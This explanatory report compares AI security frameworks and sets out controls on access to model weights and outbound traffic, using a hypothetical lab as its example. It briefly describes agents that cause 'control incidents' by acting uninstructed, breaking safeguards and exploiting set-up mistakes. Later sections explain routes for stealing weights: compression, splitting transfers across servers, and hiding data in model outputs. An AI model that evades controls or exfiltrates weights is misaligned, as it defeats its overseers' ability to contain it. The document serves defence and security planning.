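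Almost none of these frameworks are mandatory for private AI laboratories. US federal agencies must use SP 800-53 and can require suppliers to follow parts of it by contract. ISO/IEC 27001 certification becomes mandatory in practice when large customers refuse to buy without it. The rest are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### The catalogue that others build on

Organisations are meant to select controls from SP 800-53 rather than apply them all. NIST offers three ready-made selections, with 149 controls for systems whose failure would do little harm, 287 for moderate harm and 370 for severe harm. Most controls contain blanks, such as a time limit or a list of actions, which the organisation fills in.

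An overlay is a document that adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST has written one for supercomputers, for example. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the writer of an overlay can select controls, modify them for unusual risks, add guidance on how to apply them, and set the values that the catalogue leaves blank.

Several other bodies have based their AI work on the SP 800-53 catalogue. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* matches threats to AI systems with SP 800-53 controls and discusses the remaining risk. The US Department of Defense has a guide to tailoring security controls for AI systems from purchase to disposal. The draft SL5 standard is an overlay on SP 800-53. A page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists three reasons for this choice: high-security organisations already use the catalogue, organisations that use it can easily adopt an overlay, and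 the format shows exactly what is new.

A common catalogue of controls saves work because a laboratory can reuse the same evidence. For example, proof that two people approve every copy of its model weights can be used to show compliance with RAND's control set, to satisfy a government customer and, with some rewording to match ISO's terms, to satisfy an ISO auditor.

The disadvantage is that NIST wrote the catalogue for general information systems. Its control SC-28 protects stored information, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) names it among the baseline expectations for developers of such models. SC-28 works as well for a checkpoint in object storage as for a personnel file, but it does not protect weights while they are in an accelerator's memory. An organisation using the catalogue has to work out which controls matter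 for weights and how to set the parameters that the catalogue leaves open.

### RAND's control set for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls to be introduced in stages within six to 12 months.

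The new set is much more specific than the earlier guidance. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* notes that RAND's 2024 report referred to SP 800-171 or an equivalent for SL3. SP 800-171 is a shorter NIST list for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and the edition current at the time had 110 requirements. They are meant to keep that information confidential, which makes them relevant to preventing the theft of weights, but NIST designed them for documents rather than model weights.

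RAND also differs from NIST in starting with an attacker and the routes open to that attacker, so each control has a stated purpose. An organisation that uses NIST's ready-made selections of controls rates the harm if a system fails and takes the list for that rating. Two systems with the same rating get the same list, even if a foreign state wants to break into one and nobody wants to break into the other. Knowing a control's purpose helps most when an engineer asks to drop it because it slows research. The security team can look up which routes the control blocks and decide whether something else already blocks them.

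The number of vectors suggests that the new set covers much the same ground as RAND's earlier work. RAND's 2024 list had 38 vectors, and 30 remain without the eight that were feasible only for states. There are more than eight controls for every vector on average, and the average number that work against each vector must be higher, because one control often works against several.

RAND's set of 262 controls is a little shorter than NIST's selection for moderate harm, if RAND counts enhancements as NIST does. A laboratory would have to put about one control in place every working day to finish in a year, or about two to finish in six months. A laboratory that rents its machines would have less to do, because the cloud provider already operates many of the physical controls.

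The table shows what working with such controls involves, using paraphrased controls from NIST's catalogue and settings that Larkfield might choose. RAND's adapted wording may differ.

| Control | Larkfield's setting | Route it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2): two authorised people approve listed actions | Copying weights out of their main store | A criminal bribes or threatens one employee | Two employees acting together, or a second approver who never looks |
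| IA-5(7): no unencrypted passwords or keys in programs or stored files | All code, notebooks and container images | An intruder finds a key and logs in with it | A key stolen from a running program |
| SC-7(5): block network traffic unless a rule allows it | Every connection out of the weight store | Malicious code sends the file to an outside server | Traffic to a permitted destination that the attacker also controls |
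| SC-28(1): encrypt stored information | All checkpoints and finished weights | Someone copies the storage without the key | A job that has permission to decrypt the file |
| CM-14: install only software with an approved digital signature | Container images and drivers | An attacker replaces a package with an altered one | A package altered before its supplier signed it |
| PS-4: end access when employment ends | Within one hour, including cloud keys | A former employee logs in again | An employee who copies the weights before resigning |

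No row's controls stop every version of the attack, and the last column shows why RAND needs so many controls. Larkfield's departing employee, for example, could take the file a week before resigning. PS-4 would then apply too late, and Larkfield would depend on the approval rule and the network block.

The set is meant to prevent the theft of weights. It does not aim to protect algorithmic insights, which RAND covers in its separate ISL scale. A laboratory that meets the set in full could still train on poisoned data or lose a month of work to ransomware. The set is also not designed to stop a standard operation by a foreign intelligence service.

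The estimate of six to 12 months also needs some caution. In 2024, RAND picked out seven measures for leading laboratories to take first:

- keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- harden the interfaces through which weights could leave
- hire outside testers to attack the defences
- build in redundant layers of defence
- set up a programme against insider threats
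- use confidential computing, which keeps data protected from the host machine's owner during processing.

RAND found that none was in wide use and that all were feasible within a year. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that a former White House security official who has studied both companies told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that they were "not even fully" at SL3. RAND could still be right, because "feasible" means that an organisation could do the work if it made it a priority, and a laboratory racing its competitors may not. Larkfield's system is also far smaller than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But no public example shows a leading laboratory going from ordinary security to SL3 in a year, so RAND's estimate is unconfirmed.

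RAND described its 2024 benchmarks as guidelines and warned against treating them as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. A laboratory's statement that it meets SL3 is therefore its own claim, and readers should ask who checked it.

### NIST's documents on AI and their status

NIST has published or drafted several documents on AI security. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their writing. Older documents keep their titles, but in NIST documents from October 2026 onwards, "SI systems" means AI systems of any kind, including ordinary ones.

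For a laboratory that trains models, the most useful finished document is SP 800-218A, which NIST published in July 2024. It extends NIST's general guidance on secure software development to generative AI and to powerful general-purpose models. NIST says it identifies the model artefacts that are critical for security and good practices for securing them. Its recommendations include protecting weights from unauthorised access and changes, and confirming the integrity of training data before use. Because these are practices rather than detailed controls, the development team still has to choose settings such as how long a credential lasts.

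The Cyber AI Profile, NIST IR 8596, applies the outcomes in the CSF to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first deals directly with a laboratory's own models, while the other two concern any organisation with a security team.

NIST's control overlays are meant to supply the detail that the Profile lacks. The idea came from people who attended a workshop on the Profile, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* presents the two as complementary. An organisation would use the Profile to decide which outcomes matter and an overlay to find the SP 800-53 controls that achieve them.

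The overlays are late. NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of a single volume, on predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), and asked for comments by mid-February. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no published overlay at the start of December.

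Four of the project's five use cases are for organisations that use AI, whether as generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents or groups of agents. The fifth, "Security Controls for AI Developers", is for organisations that build models. In the outline, NIST (2026) numbered the developers' volume IR 8605C and placed it fourth in the order of release, after an overview and the volumes on predictive and generative AI. None of those three has been released, so a laboratory should not postpone its own security work to wait for the developers' volume.

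The overlay for developers would still be useful, because NIST plans to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and in AI 800-1, its draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Until then, laboratories have to do this mapping themselves. RAND's set of measures already covers part of it for model weights, but nothing equivalent exists yet for training data and code. The overlays will be optional, since NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

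NIST also maintains a threat taxonomy for AI, AI 100-2, whose final version dates from March 2025. It classifies attacks on machine-learning models, such as poisoned data and misleading inputs, so it complements ordinary hacking taxonomies but cannot replace them. For a time, it was the only publication that NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed as directly related to the overlays project.

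The newest document addresses the danger from a laboratory's own agents. On 16 October 2026, NIST, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover five stages: preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the central term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's rules or safeguards. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary security incident.

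The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task needs, discarding machines after one use, and sending permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. They ask operators to watch especially for copying of model weights and for models running without monitoring. Operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that a training run should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

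Of the government documents, this one most closely matches the agents on Larkfield's threat list. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga points out two gaps. The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so they don't count them as control incidents. The monitoring they recommend covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not the credentials an agent uses to act. A security company has an interest in finding gaps, but both matter for a laboratory whose agents share one service account. Larkfield should treat prompt injection and misused credentials as urgently as control incidents, whatever it calls them.

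### The other frameworks compared

Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 and has since helped to found the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that develops shared guidance. Also in 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and America's CISA led the development of guidelines for developers. ETSI, a European standards body, turned a British government code of practice into baseline security requirements for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for AI in general, and covers an AI system's effects on people as much as its security. Cisco's 2025 framework is a taxonomy that covers both attacks on AI systems and harmful behaviour by them.

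The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, with separate advice for different kinds of company. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers the matrix's controls in 18 domains for companies that develop, train and distribute models.

| Framework | Issuer | What the user gets | Mainly for | How binding | Training infrastructure? |
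|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 control set (2026) | RAND | Catalogue of controls | Developers with valuable weights | Voluntary | Yes, as far as it affects weights |
| SP 800-53 | NIST | Catalogue of controls | Any organisation | Compulsory for US federal agencies | Yes, after adaptation |
| SP 800-218A (2024) | NIST | Development practices | Producers and buyers of models | Voluntary | Partly: code, data and weights |
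| Cyber AI Profile (draft, 2025) | NIST | List of outcomes | Any organisation that uses or faces AI | Voluntary | In general terms |
| COSIS overlays (unpublished) | NIST | Adapted controls | Users of AI, with one volume for developers | Voluntary | In the developers' volume |
| Agent incident practices (2026) | NIST, NSA and CISA | Practices for incidents | Organisations that train or test agents | Voluntary | Yes, where agents run |
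| SAIF (2023) | Google | Principles and a map of risks | Builders and users of AI | Voluntary | Yes, broadly |
| CoSAI guidance | CoSAI | Practical papers by topic | Builders and users of AI | Voluntary | Some papers, such as those on suppliers |
| Secure AI guidelines (2023) | NCSC, CISA and partners | Recommendations by stage | Providers of AI systems | Voluntary | Yes, in brief |
| AI baseline | ETSI | Principles with specific provisions | Developers and operators | Voluntary | Yes, in brief |
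| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC | Certifiable management system | Any organisation | Voluntary; customers may insist | Only if the scope includes it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC | Certifiable management system | Builders and users of AI | Voluntary; customers may insist | Little on security |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Catalogue of controls | Cloud and AI companies, by role | Voluntary | Yes, for model providers |
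| ATLAS | MITRE | Threat taxonomy | Security teams | Voluntary | Partly; ATT&CK covers the rest |
| AI security and safety framework (2025) | Cisco | Threat taxonomy | Security teams | Voluntary | Partly; most entries concern models and applications |

The last column matters most to a laboratory. Only the catalogues are detailed enough to help secure a cluster like Larkfield's. Many of the other documents mention infrastructure but give only a general instruction to secure it. Among the catalogues, only RAND's starts from the threat of a specified class of attacker stealing model weights.

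The AI Controls Matrix is the main alternative to RAND's set as a starting point. It is broader and suits a company whose customers ask about every aspect of its AI service. RAND's set is better for a laboratory that wants to know whether a criminal group could steal its model. A team that gave both equal weight would spend much of its time reconciling the two lists.

### Combining frameworks at Larkfield

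It makes sense to choose one catalogue as a base and use everything else to correct it. Larkfield already rates attackers on RAND's scale and mainly fears the theft of weights, so it chooses RAND's SL3 set. It then goes through five steps.

**1. Sorting the controls by who has to act.** Suppose Larkfield's cloud provider handles 70 of the 262 controls alone, such as guards and locks at the data centre, and shares another 60 with Larkfield. Larkfield handles the remaining 132 itself. For the provider's 70, Larkfield asks for audit reports and checks that they cover the buildings and services it uses. It has to act on the other 192, or 16 a month for a year. If this takes three engineers at $250,000 each, the work costs $750,000, about 9% of the cost of training its latest model.

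The second step is to fill in the details that the framework leaves open. A rule that access must end within an hour is easier to check than a rule that it must end "promptly". Larkfield also lists the systems each control applies to, because applying the strictest settings to the whole laboratory would obstruct researchers who never work with the model weights.

**3. Additions to the base.** SL3 is about theft, so Larkfield needs additional measures for its two other targets, which concern changes to training code and recovery. It takes practices for code and training data from SP 800-218A, and backup and recovery controls from SP 800-53. For its agents, it uses the October 2026 practices and adds credential monitoring, which they lack. The insight levels ISL2 and ISL3 cover its know-how.

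**4. Look for routes that nothing blocks.** Larkfield goes through its list of attackers using ATT&CK and ATLAS, and checks which control would stop each technique. This reveals a route that the first three steps missed. Larkfield trains on some of the drawings that customers upload, with their permission, and a hostile customer could upload drawings that teach the model to misread a certain kind of joint. The thief that SL3 is designed to stop would have no reason to do this. Larkfield adds a control that keeps customers' drawings out of training until someone has checked them.

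**5. Ranking the controls.** Larkfield ranks controls by how many of its listed attackers they would hinder, and by cost. The ranking need not take long. Six American compliance specialists each took about four hours to rate the costs and benefits of all 110 requirements in SP 800-171.

| Period | Work | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 and 2 | Replace the shared service account, remove keys from code, and find and delete stray copies of the weights | Every attacker on the list could use one of these, and the fixes are cheap. |
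| Months 3 to 6 | Reduce the 34 people who can read the weights, require two approvals for copying, and block traffic out of the weight store by default | These stop insiders and criminal groups, but researchers need time to change their habits. |
| Months 7 to 12 | Set up the insider-threat programme, check suppliers, rehearse recovery, and hire outside testers | These depend on other people or on earlier steps. |

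Certification comes last, if at all. If an aircraft manufacturer refuses to upload drawings unless Larkfield has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, Larkfield can reuse most of its existing evidence. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* cites published mappings between SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, and between SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, which a defence customer might require. It treats the matches as approximate, so Larkfield would still have to check each one. Larkfield should also name the training cluster in the certificate's scope. Leaving it out would be cheaper but would mislead the customer about what the auditor had examined.

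### Whether control lists reward paperwork

Many security engineers distrust control lists because assessors can read a policy much faster than they can test a system, so an organisation that wants a good result writes policies. The American retailer Target passed an assessment under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had taken the details of about 40 million cards from its systems.

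Larkfield could make the same mistake with its two-approval rule. If the second approver agrees to every request within five seconds, the log shows perfect compliance and a bribed employee still gets the weights. A list of 262 controls makes this mistake more tempting, because implementing a trivial control raises the completion rate as much as implementing a vital one.

The best approach is to link each control to an attack and count the control as finished only when it has stopped that attack in a test. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit with its own list of controls, has done the first step. Inside Cybersecurity reports that CIS compared its safeguards with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, and found that they defend against about 86% of those techniques. CIS also sorted the safeguards into three groups by difficulty and cost, after companies kept asking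 what to do first. CIS says even the easiest group gives good protection against the five main types of attack, including ransomware and misuse by insiders.

That 86% comes from CIS's own model and assumes that the safeguards work as intended. The critics doubt this, so organisations also have to test the safeguards. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies, in their October 2026 practices, ask operators to have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. After an incident, operators should confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown all work before they restart any agents. At Larkfield, a tester could ask to copy the weights for an invented reason. If the second approver agrees, the control is not in place, even if the written policy is good.

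This answers the objection for technical controls and simple procedures. It works less well for an insider-threat programme, because Larkfield can hardly test its staff by offering them bribes. For controls of that kind, Larkfield has to rely on judgement and on records of what the programme has done, and an organisation can produce such records without becoming any safer.

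## Controlling access to model weights and how fast they can leave

To steal weights over a network, an attacker has to read the files and then move them out of the organisation. Access controls make it harder to read the files, and limits on outbound traffic slow the transfer. Larkfield starts with access controls because it can tighten permissions with tools it already rents from its cloud provider, whereas a traffic limit takes longer to set without interrupting customers.

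### Finding every copy

To keep all copies of its weights on a few monitored systems, as RAND advised in 2024, an organisation first has to find the existing copies. They are easy to look for because the files are so large. Larkfield lists every file or folder above 10 gigabytes in its cloud storage, on its machines' disks and in its backups, and asks each owner what it is. It also compares each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with the hashes of its known checkpoints. This identifies exact copies that someone has renamed, but not copies converted to another format, which the search by size picks out.

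Suppose the search finds 41 copies of Larkfield's models, and 30 are leftovers from old evaluations. Larkfield deletes the 30, along with any earlier versions that the object storage keeps after a deletion. It moves the other 11 into one storage account with its own permissions and logs.

Stray copies of model weights will return unless controls prevent them. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), technical controls stop anyone from writing the company's weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Copies at partner companies need a different approach, because a laboratory cannot delete or monitor them by itself. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and requires partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model.

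### Replacing standing access with requests

Thirty-four Larkfield employees have standing access to the weights, so their permission stays in force even when they are not using it. A thief who takes over any of their accounts can read the files at any hour, which leaves the weights exposed for 34 × 168 = 5,712 account-hours a week. If only six people need the weights, each for two four-hour sessions a week, limiting access to those sessions would cut the exposure by more than 99%, to 48 account-hours.

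In June 2024, OpenAI described an internal service called AccessManager that sent each access request to the approvers named in the resource's policy. Policies varied in strictness. Storage containing model weights required multi-party approval, meaning that at least two authorised people had to consent to a sensitive action. Access to sensitive resources expired after a set time unless someone renewed it.

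AccessManager also addressed a common cause of excessive permissions, employees asking for a broad role because they do not know exactly what they need. Users could search for a resource, and GPT-4 would suggest narrower roles that gave access to it. Users checked the suggestion when they made the request, and approvers checked it again where the policy required their approval. OpenAI's account does not include how long grants lasted or how many employees could request one, and most of the benefit depends on those two numbers.

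Anthropic introduced a similar rule in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed these protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

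Larkfield writes its own rules on the same pattern.

| Action | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation job reads a checkpoint | The shared service account can read everything. | The job's own identity can read that one checkpoint for an hour. Nobody has to approve the read. |
| A researcher opens the weights directly | 34 people can do so at any time. | A colleague from another team approves, and access ends after four hours. |
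| Someone copies weights to another store | The same 34 people can do so. | Two people besides the requester approve one file and one destination, and access ends when the copy is complete. |
| Someone changes these rules | Any administrator can do so. | Two administrators agree, and the head of security gets an alert. |

The last row matters as much as the others because an administrator who can edit the list of approvers on their own can get round every other rule. Larkfield also needs an emergency procedure. If the service fails overnight, two on-call engineers can approve access, and the head of security reviews their decision the next day. Without such a procedure, engineers would probably keep a hidden administrator account for emergencies, and a thief could find it.

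In a later, undated document on its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its systems, intellectual property and models. It says nobody gets such access without its direct approval, but does not mention standing access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April 2026. The effort reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, though Anthropic does not say by how much. This implies that some standing access had survived the approval rule of 2025. For the wider effort, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

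### Signing in

A thief who can sign in as an approver can approve a request from another stolen account. Many companies protect sign-in with a password and a six-digit code, but a fake login page can collect both and pass them to the real page within seconds. A hardware security key prevents this by signing a challenge from the website with a signature that covers the site's domain name, so the real site rejects a signature made for the fake one.

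Security keys protect only the sign-in itself. Afterwards, the employee's laptop holds a session token, a temporary proof of identity that malicious software can copy. Several of the measures that Anthropic listed in February 2026 limit what a thief can do with a stolen token:

- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can authenticate to systems containing weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to authenticate again every hour.
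- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

A thief who controls the employee's laptop may pass all three checks. Anthropic tries to prevent that by letting only pre-approved software run on staff devices. If this fails, the thief still has to persuade a second person to approve the request.

### Credentials for programs

Most reads of the weights come from programs, which cannot touch a security key. The stored key of Larkfield's shared service account works for anyone who finds it in a notebook or a container image, so Larkfield replaces it with short-lived workload identities. An evaluation job gets one in four steps:

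1. When the job starts, Kubernetes gives its pod a signed token that states the job's identity and when the token expires.
2. The job sends the token to the cloud provider's identity service.
3. The identity service checks the signature and looks up what that identity may do.
4. It returns a credential that can read one checkpoint for an hour.

Nobody has to store a key or remember to change it, and the storage log now records which job read which file.

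Any code that runs in a pod can use the pod's workload identity, so a researcher who can start an arbitrary job under the evaluation identity can still read the weights. If Larkfield allowed this, the 34 people it took off the access list would still have the same access through the scheduler. It therefore reserves the evaluation identity for evaluation code that a second person has reviewed, and notebooks cannot use it. Researchers can still choose which tests to run and with what settings, but they wait for a review if they need to change the code.

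Under ASL-3, Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to code repositories containing weights or security infrastructure, and extra reviews of some changes. It assigns owners to the most important parts of these repositories and uses Claude to help review routine changes to less sensitive files. By August 2026, it also required internal services to verify one another's identity before communicating.

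Some fixed secrets will remain, for example where a supplier of engineering drawings accepts only a password. OpenAI kept such secrets in key-management services, which store them centrally and release them only to authorised programs and people. A key-management service can also control access to the weights themselves. Larkfield encrypts each checkpoint with a separate data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service. To read the checkpoint, a job sends the service a request to decrypt the data key, and the service checks the job's identity and records the request. Larkfield can withdraw one permission to make every encrypted copy of that checkpoint unreadable to the job, including copies that Larkfield's search missed. This does not protect copies that someone has already decrypted.

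### Insiders, and approval by habit

These measures work best against outsiders who use someone else's account, because insiders sign in as themselves and may have a good reason to ask for access.

They also include people employed by other companies. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was reachable this way for about two weeks. The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),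 a commentary on the company's report of that month, notes that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

The only insiders ASL-3 aims to stop are "basic" ones, whom Anthropic defines as having no access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has lasting access to such systems, or who can request temporary access, is a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope. Replacing lasting access with temporary access on request therefore brings nobody into scope. In February 2026 Anthropic kept the exclusion and said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment than it had yet made. RAND's SL3 is stricter on this point, since its insider starts with significant access to sensitive resources. Larkfield is aiming for SL3, so it cannot adopt Anthropic's scope even if it adopts Anthropic's controls.

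For insiders who are allowed to request access to model weights, the main obstacle is the second person who must approve the request, and that person may approve it out of habit. Suppose an approver sees 20 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. On average, the first malicious request arrives after 500 working days, or about two years. By then the approver has approved thousands of harmless requests and has little reason to read the next one closely.

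Anthropic has seen this happen with Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks users before it runs commands they haven't already allowed. Anthropic found the check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, and thinks this is probably because nearly all the commands are harmless, so users stop being careful. Something similar happened with training environments, the tasks on which models practise. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that in some cases automated monitors flagged a flawed environment and human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false positive. Neither example involves requests for weights, and people may take more care over those, but a long series of harmless requests would wear down their attention in the same way.

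The best remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Larkfield's evaluation jobs read weights hundreds of times a week, so under its rules software handles those approvals. That leaves about ten requests a week from people, few enough for the approver to phone each requester. The request form shows the file, its size and its destination, and the approver must write down why the task cannot run inside the weight store. Once a month, the security team repeats its test with an invented request. As a result, about one request in 40 is one the approver should refuse, and refusing becomes a normal part of the job.

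Software can help with the checking, but the work still requires human attention. For more than 90% of its employees, Anthropic has a model check at least a tenth of the edits and commands that Claude Code produces. In an early test, the model caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks. In use, it raises about 10,000 flags a week. Another model filters out common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts.

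Even a careful approver can only judge the reason for a request, but a researcher with a genuine task may start copying the weights as soon as access begins. The network then determines how much of the file gets out.

### How long a copy takes

The time to copy a file equals its size divided by the permitted transfer rate. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, copying it takes about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. Most other valuable files are far too small for a rate limit to protect them. A 5-megabyte engineering drawing takes only 40 seconds to copy at 1 megabit per second.

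The limit has to apply where traffic leaves the protected environment, because programs inside it need to read weights quickly. The default rule blocks outbound connections, and the limit applies to the few exceptions it allows.

A rate limit slows theft, which helps only if someone notices in time. Suppose the security team has a 5% chance each day of detecting a copy in progress. The thief has about a 74% chance of finishing a six-day copy undetected (0.95⁶), but less than a 1% chance of finishing a 93-day copy (0.95⁹³). This calculation is optimistic because it treats each day as an independent chance of detection, when a method that evades the monitoring on the first day may well keep evading it.

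Anthropic introduced bandwidth limits of this kind with ASL-3. *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes many of the programme's more than 100 controls as best practices established by other security-conscious organisations, but calls the bandwidth controls more specific to protecting weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect intrusions.

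In 2025 Anthropic described its limits on the rate of outbound data as preliminary. It expected to lower them until an intruder who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed, and said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. The February 2026 report claims only that the limits make stealing several terabytes slower and easier to detect, which is short of the 2025 goal. Neither document gives the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to copy Claude's weights.

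### The conflict with serving customers

A limit on outbound traffic cannot be lower than the traffic that customers pay for. It takes 16 bits to identify one token out of about 65,000, so a service that produces a million output tokens a second needs at least 16 megabits per second. At that rate, 1 terabyte of model weights can leave in about six days.

Real services also need spare capacity for busy periods. If average traffic is half the limit, a thief could use the other half and copy the terabyte in under 12 days without slowing the service.

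Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which Ryan Greenblatt first published in 2024, is the most detailed public argument for a very low upload limit. Greenblatt hoped that an organisation might cap the total data a model ever sends out at less than the size of the model, so that no thief could get the whole file through the network. He reasoned that a company whose best model produced far more text than this would do better to spend the money on training a better one. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, put the chance at about 25% that the idea could cheaply force thieves to break into the building instead, and at about 60% that upload limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

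A later estimate makes the lifetime cap look unlikely for a large provider. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, Roy Rinberg guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 terabyte. At that rate, a year's output is several hundred times the size of the model. The estimate is rough because it scales up figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. A reader replied with an estimate of 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each data centre and 1 to 10 terabytes for a model, which gives a similar ratio.

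Providers can still reduce how much traffic has to leave. Greenblatt suggested generating several answers but sending only the best one, and keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside. Researchers who use a model heavily could work on machines within the protected zone. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues recommends similar measures for its "weight enclave", the isolated zone for systems that handle protected weights. It calls for hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing traffic, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody detects the theft.

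Answers can also be compressed before they leave. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model whose theft would matter less runs on both sides of the boundary. It predicts each token of the answer, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct the prediction, so better predictions reduce the amount of data that has to cross. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the paper behind Rinberg's post, tests such methods. With small additions trained for particular subjects, text from real chatbot conversations compressed to about 9% of its original size. Rinberg estimates that this would extend the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from one day to ten.

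The paper also tests a more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it. Each reply takes one bit. This recovered 23% to 72% of the difference between the two models on the easier problem sets, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Rinberg does not consider the method ready for use because it fails on too many questions.

### Smaller files, many exits and slow leaks

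Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves could cut the time for a theft from months to days by compressing the weights. They tested models much smaller than a laboratory's best, so the time saved on a leading model is uncertain, but defenders should plan for some saving. The table shows how the times for a 1-terabyte model change if a thief compresses it to a tenth of its size.

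| Permitted rate | Full file | A tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 16 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to protect the weights themselves. They favoured a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. It adds little overhead and is fairly robust, but it helps only after the weights have been stolen.

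A thief may also split the file across servers. If each of 1,000 servers has its own limit of 1 megabit per second, together they can send a terabyte in a little over two hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the total traffic across all exits, including links to other clouds and backup sites. An organisation that uses several cloud providers has to add up traffic that different companies measure.

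Slow leaks are harder to find because they can hide inside ordinary answers. An intruder who controls a server could encode data in its choice of words while customers still get sensible text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking whether the model really produced the text. A language model chooses each token using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so a separate, trusted server that knows the seed can run the same prompt and compare the tokens. Small differences between chips and software cause some mismatches even without tampering, and an intruder can hide only as much data as fits within them.

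On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check slowed the possible leak more than 200-fold, so a theft that would have taken one day would take over 200. The slowest leaks may then be harmless to the owner, because the model would be out of date before the thief had all of it. The method works only if the intruder does not control the trusted server. One of the five researchers works at Anthropic, but the paper does not claim that Anthropic uses the method.

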